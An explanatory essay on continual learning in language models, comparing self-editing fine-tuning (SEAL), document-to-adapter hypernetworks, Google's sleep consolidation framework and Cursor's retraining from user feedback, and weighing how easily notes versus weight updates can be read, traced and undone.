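*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning. The model reads a passage and lists implications, and a program trains a low-rank adapter on the list. The program then tests the changed model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

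An outer loop trains the model to write better lists. The model writes several lists for each passage, the program trains a separate copy of the model on each list, and the model then trains on the lists that helped most. This raised accuracy on the questions from 33.5% to 47.0%, slightly above the accuracy reached by training on lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The method automates what Lampinen and colleagues did when they added inferences to their training data.

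Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The model chose how to rotate or resize the examples, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens counted towards the loss. After training in the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before and none when the model only read the examples. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings, and a configuration designed by people still did better.

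The model therefore controls part of its own update, since it writes the data and, for the puzzles, selects some settings. An outside program determines when to train, what form the weight changes take and which lists count as successes. To judge success, it needs questions with known answers. VentureBeat's *Beyond static AI* gives the example of a programming assistant that must learn a company's own software framework. The billing company could write test questions for its ledger but would struggle to write them for an engineer's sense of which modules break together.

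Synced's *MIT Researchers Unveil “SEAL”* (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledge catastrophic forgetting and the amount of computation required as limitations. The method requires so much computation because scoring one list means training and testing a whole copy of the model.

### An adapter made from a document

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe a way to change the weights without running gradient descent on each new document. It builds on context distillation, in which a model trains to give the same answers without a document as it gives with the document in its context. If $c$ is the document, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer, the training minimises the difference between two distributions:

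$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. $\theta_c$ stands for the new weights, which must substitute for the document. Training them properly for one document takes many questions and many gradient steps.

Doc-to-LoRA replaces those steps with a second network of 309 million weights, called a hypernetwork. Its developers train it in advance on a large collection of documents and questions. After that, it takes the language model's internal vectors for a new document and produces a finished adapter in one pass. On questions that combine facts from long documents, Charakorn and colleagues got these results:

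| Method | Score, relative to reading the document | Time to absorb the document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the actual test question | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |

The top row isn't realistic, because nobody knows the test question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation on hundreds or thousands of questions would beat their method but take far longer.

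On shorter passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score of a model that had the passage in its context, so a retrieved note is still the better choice when accuracy matters most. But the adapter uses much less memory. Answering questions about a 128,000-token document took less than 50 megabytes of extra memory with the adapter, compared with more than 12 gigabytes with the document in context. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that, because the adapter was trained only on questions about the document, the changed model may assume every later question is about it too.

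Here a person or program picks the document, and the hypernetwork, whose own weights stay fixed, determines the update, so the language model does not control how it changes. The resulting adapter is also easy to treat as a kind of note, since software can save it to disk, load it for one request and remove it for the next.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports clear gains over earlier generators, but its results remain behind those of a model with the full context. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With the generated adapter and no text in its context, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in unseen documents, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would reproduce a 20-token ledger note perfectly only about 4% of the time. *Internalizer* presents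 its system as a basis to build on and leaves tests on real tasks for later.

### Consolidation during sleep

Google's sleep framework, described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), addresses what happens after many such changes. It draws on the division of labour between the hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex, which learns slowly. Its networks have several blocks of weights that update at different rates. A fast block might update every 1,000 steps and a slower one every 10,000.

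Every update to the fast block could overwrite something useful. Before applying one, the system therefore goes through a consolidation phase:

1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't use them yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights in the slower block.
3. It trains only those weights, so that the model with the coming update still behaves like the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears temporary weights in the fast block for reuse.

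A phase called dreaming follows. The model writes synthetic training examples while a random part of the network is switched on, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the most promising examples, trains copies of the model on them and rewards the examples that improve performance, much as SEAL does. Behrouz and colleagues compared the two on SEAL's test, asking questions about passages that were no longer in the context:

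| System | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages themselves | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the synthetic examples. Consolidation matters more for keeping what the model has learned. The best evidence for this is a test that compared learning to translate Kalamang and then Manchu with learning each language alone. Models that learned both in sequence from context lost most of their gains. The model with the most consolidation stages did nearly as well in sequence as when it learned each language alone. Models that used ordinary fine-tuning or trained key-value caches forgot badly.

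That is a real success against forgetting, but the comparison leaves out the obvious memory system, which would keep the Manchu and Kalamang grammar books on disk, where neither can overwrite the other, and open the one it needs. The framework also has to keep adding or activating weights as it learns, and these experiments don't show how it would perform after years of use. In a separate test on ARC, it scored 80% to SEAL's 72.5%, a difference of three successful attempts if it, like SEAL, made 40 attempts.

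Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a blog post from October 2026, presents the method as a way for models to integrate new facts continuously. The model writes the dreams, but it sleeps after a set number of steps, and people choose the loss and the measure of improvement. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that Google's post likewise describes a fixed architecture trained under rules that humans define. Some readers had taken the method for a model that rewrites itself without supervision.

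Consolidation can also start from an ordinary external memory. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, had a frozen model read passages retrieved from Wikipedia and recorded how the passages changed its predictions. They then trained an added network of 1.54 billion weights to make similar changes without the passages. The model's average score on five sets of questions rose from 32.83% to 34.48%. This is a small gain for training on the whole of English Wikipedia, although the model had presumably seen much of it already. The added network also made some correct answers wrong, but 21% fewer than a comparable network trained separately from the model.

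Han and colleagues' system can be classified as either a frozen model with a memory or a learner that updates its weights. It resembles a frozen model with a memory because the original model never changes and an added network stores information from the retrieved text. It also resembles a learner that updates its weights because gradient descent set the added network's weights and no text remains to look up. Knowing what the system's state contains and how the model uses it is more useful for predicting what the system can do than choosing between these labels.

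### Retraining on what users accept

The AI companies have far more experience to learn from than any single customer. Patel argues that they discard the most valuable data, which comes from models doing real work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an exception. In September 2025 it described how it retrains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and users either accepted or rejected each suggestion it showed. Cursor gave an example of how to turn this into a reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

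$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor released each new version to users, collected their reactions and trained the next one. Releasing a version and gathering the data took one and a half to two hours.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited mostly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

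Tab has no control over this process. Users supply the feedback, and Cursor's training program determines how the weights change. Because everyone gets the same model, it learns what suits programmers in general. One company's practice of storing amounts in tenths of a cent would have almost no effect on the model's weights, and would be wrong for nearly everyone else. The method works because the task is short, the feedback arrives within seconds and there are millions of examples. By contrast, an engineer who chooses a new design for the billing software may not find out for a year whether it was a good one.

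### Whether faster retraining closes the gap

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a stronger claim in a footnote than in its main argument. The author thinks that if the gap between models shrinks from 50 days to a day or an hour, and the notes that each model inherits grow denser, the process becomes functionally identical to continual learning. The post adds that a learner that updates its weights could work in a similar way, by holding each hour's experience in a buffer, training the lessons into a copy of itself and then switching to the copy.

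Whether these really are the same depends on what each new model trains on. We can write a release as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \text{Train}(\theta_k, D_k)$$

where $D_k$ is the training data for that release. In the buffered version, $D_k$ contains the past hour's work. In the version with notes it may contain none of it, and the author of *Prosaic Continual Learning* says in a comment that the proposal isn't to train on data from use any more than companies do today. The billing company would then get a better reader every hour, but the ledger would still exist only in its notes. However short the gap became, this would be a memory system with frequent upgrades.

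If $D_k$ does include the company's own work, the claim is right but less surprising, because the system is then a learner that updates its weights, even if only every 50 days.

Shortening the gap would also bring back the problems the notes were meant to avoid. At ten tasks a day, a model would have 500 tasks to learn from after 50 days, but less than half a task after an hour. The post itself says that a day's or even a month's work is too little data to teach a model new things by fine-tuning. With months between releases, a developer can also train on old and new material together, or start again from fresh weights, which avoids much of the forgetting and loss of plasticity. Doing that every hour would be too expensive, so hourly updates would have to build on the previous weights.

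Some notes already reach the weights. One commenter pointed out that if people publish their documentation where AI companies collect training text, later models will know it from the start. This takes perhaps a year and only works for people who are happy to publish. Another commenter objected that businesses can't allow training on all of their internal data, and suggested that a company could fine-tune a local copy, remove sensitive material and share only the rest with the developer.

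A third commenter doubted that current models are on track to learn deep skills from context. In the commenter's example, a model can read the rules of chess and play badly, but it can't then reach the level of the best humans with a similar amount of experience. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes and play better in the next session. Frequent retraining would address the objection only if it included enough practice at the particular skill, and new general-purpose releases might not include it.

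### Reading, tracing and undoing a lesson

If a memory system and a weight-updating learner did equally good work for the billing company, the company might still prefer one because of what that one would let it do after discovering a mistake.

An engineer can read the ledger note but not an adapter of 65,536 numbers. To find out what the adapter stores, she would have to question the model, and the experiments on reversed facts show that a model may answer one question about a fact correctly and fail another. Notes may not stay readable either. *Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges that penalising length in training might push a model towards dense private shorthand. If that happened, the ever denser notes described in the footnote would lose much of their advantage over weights.

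*vSFT* (2026) points to a compromise in which people store and edit the lesson as text, and a hypernetwork turns it into an adapter only when the model needs it. The engineer could then correct the text and generate a new adapter, but she would still have to test it because the adapter may not do exactly what the text describes.

Tracing an error to its source is also easier with notes, provided the system keeps its records. *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes an example. Claude was playing Pokémon Red and had to cross a mountain from west to east. It had wrongly noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it believed it had crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic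 then had the model check its notes against the word-for-word log of the session. The model found and corrected the error, and in the next run it reached the city beyond the mountain in just under 2,000 steps.

Anthropic calls this review "dreaming" too, but it changes only the notes, not the weights. The review worked because the log still existed. The dual form that Irie and colleagues examined allows similar tracing for weights, but only if a record of the whole training run has been kept.

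Removing one lesson from the weights is harder still, because subtracting its update doesn't undo its effect on later updates. In the layer with two inputs, subtracting the first example's update of (2, 0) from the final weights of (3, 1) leaves (1, 1). A layer trained only on the second example would have weights of (3, 3), because its error on that example would have been 3 instead of 1.

A company can avoid this by saving a copy of the weights before each update and going back to an old copy when something goes wrong. This fully undoes the update, but it also discards everything the model learned afterwards. Separate adapters are more convenient, because removing one restores the original model exactly. Han and colleagues' added network has a number that scales its corrections. Setting it to zero restores the original predictions, but removes all of the network's lessons at once. In the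 sleep framework, lessons move from one block to another while the underlying weights change, so going back would probably require a saved copy.

In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, says that people trust current AI partly because its weights are static, so whatever worked yesterday should work today. He is concerned that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, with consequences for security and consistency. The same is true of a frozen model with different notes for each user, but an engineer can compare two files of notes to see what changed, and can run the model without the notes.

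The company loses some of this control through consolidation unless it keeps track of what it trained on. When the company replaces its old ledger, an engineer can delete the line about tenths of a cent in a few seconds. But if the company has also trained that line into the weights, the assistant may keep dividing by ten, and someone will have to write a new note telling it to stop.
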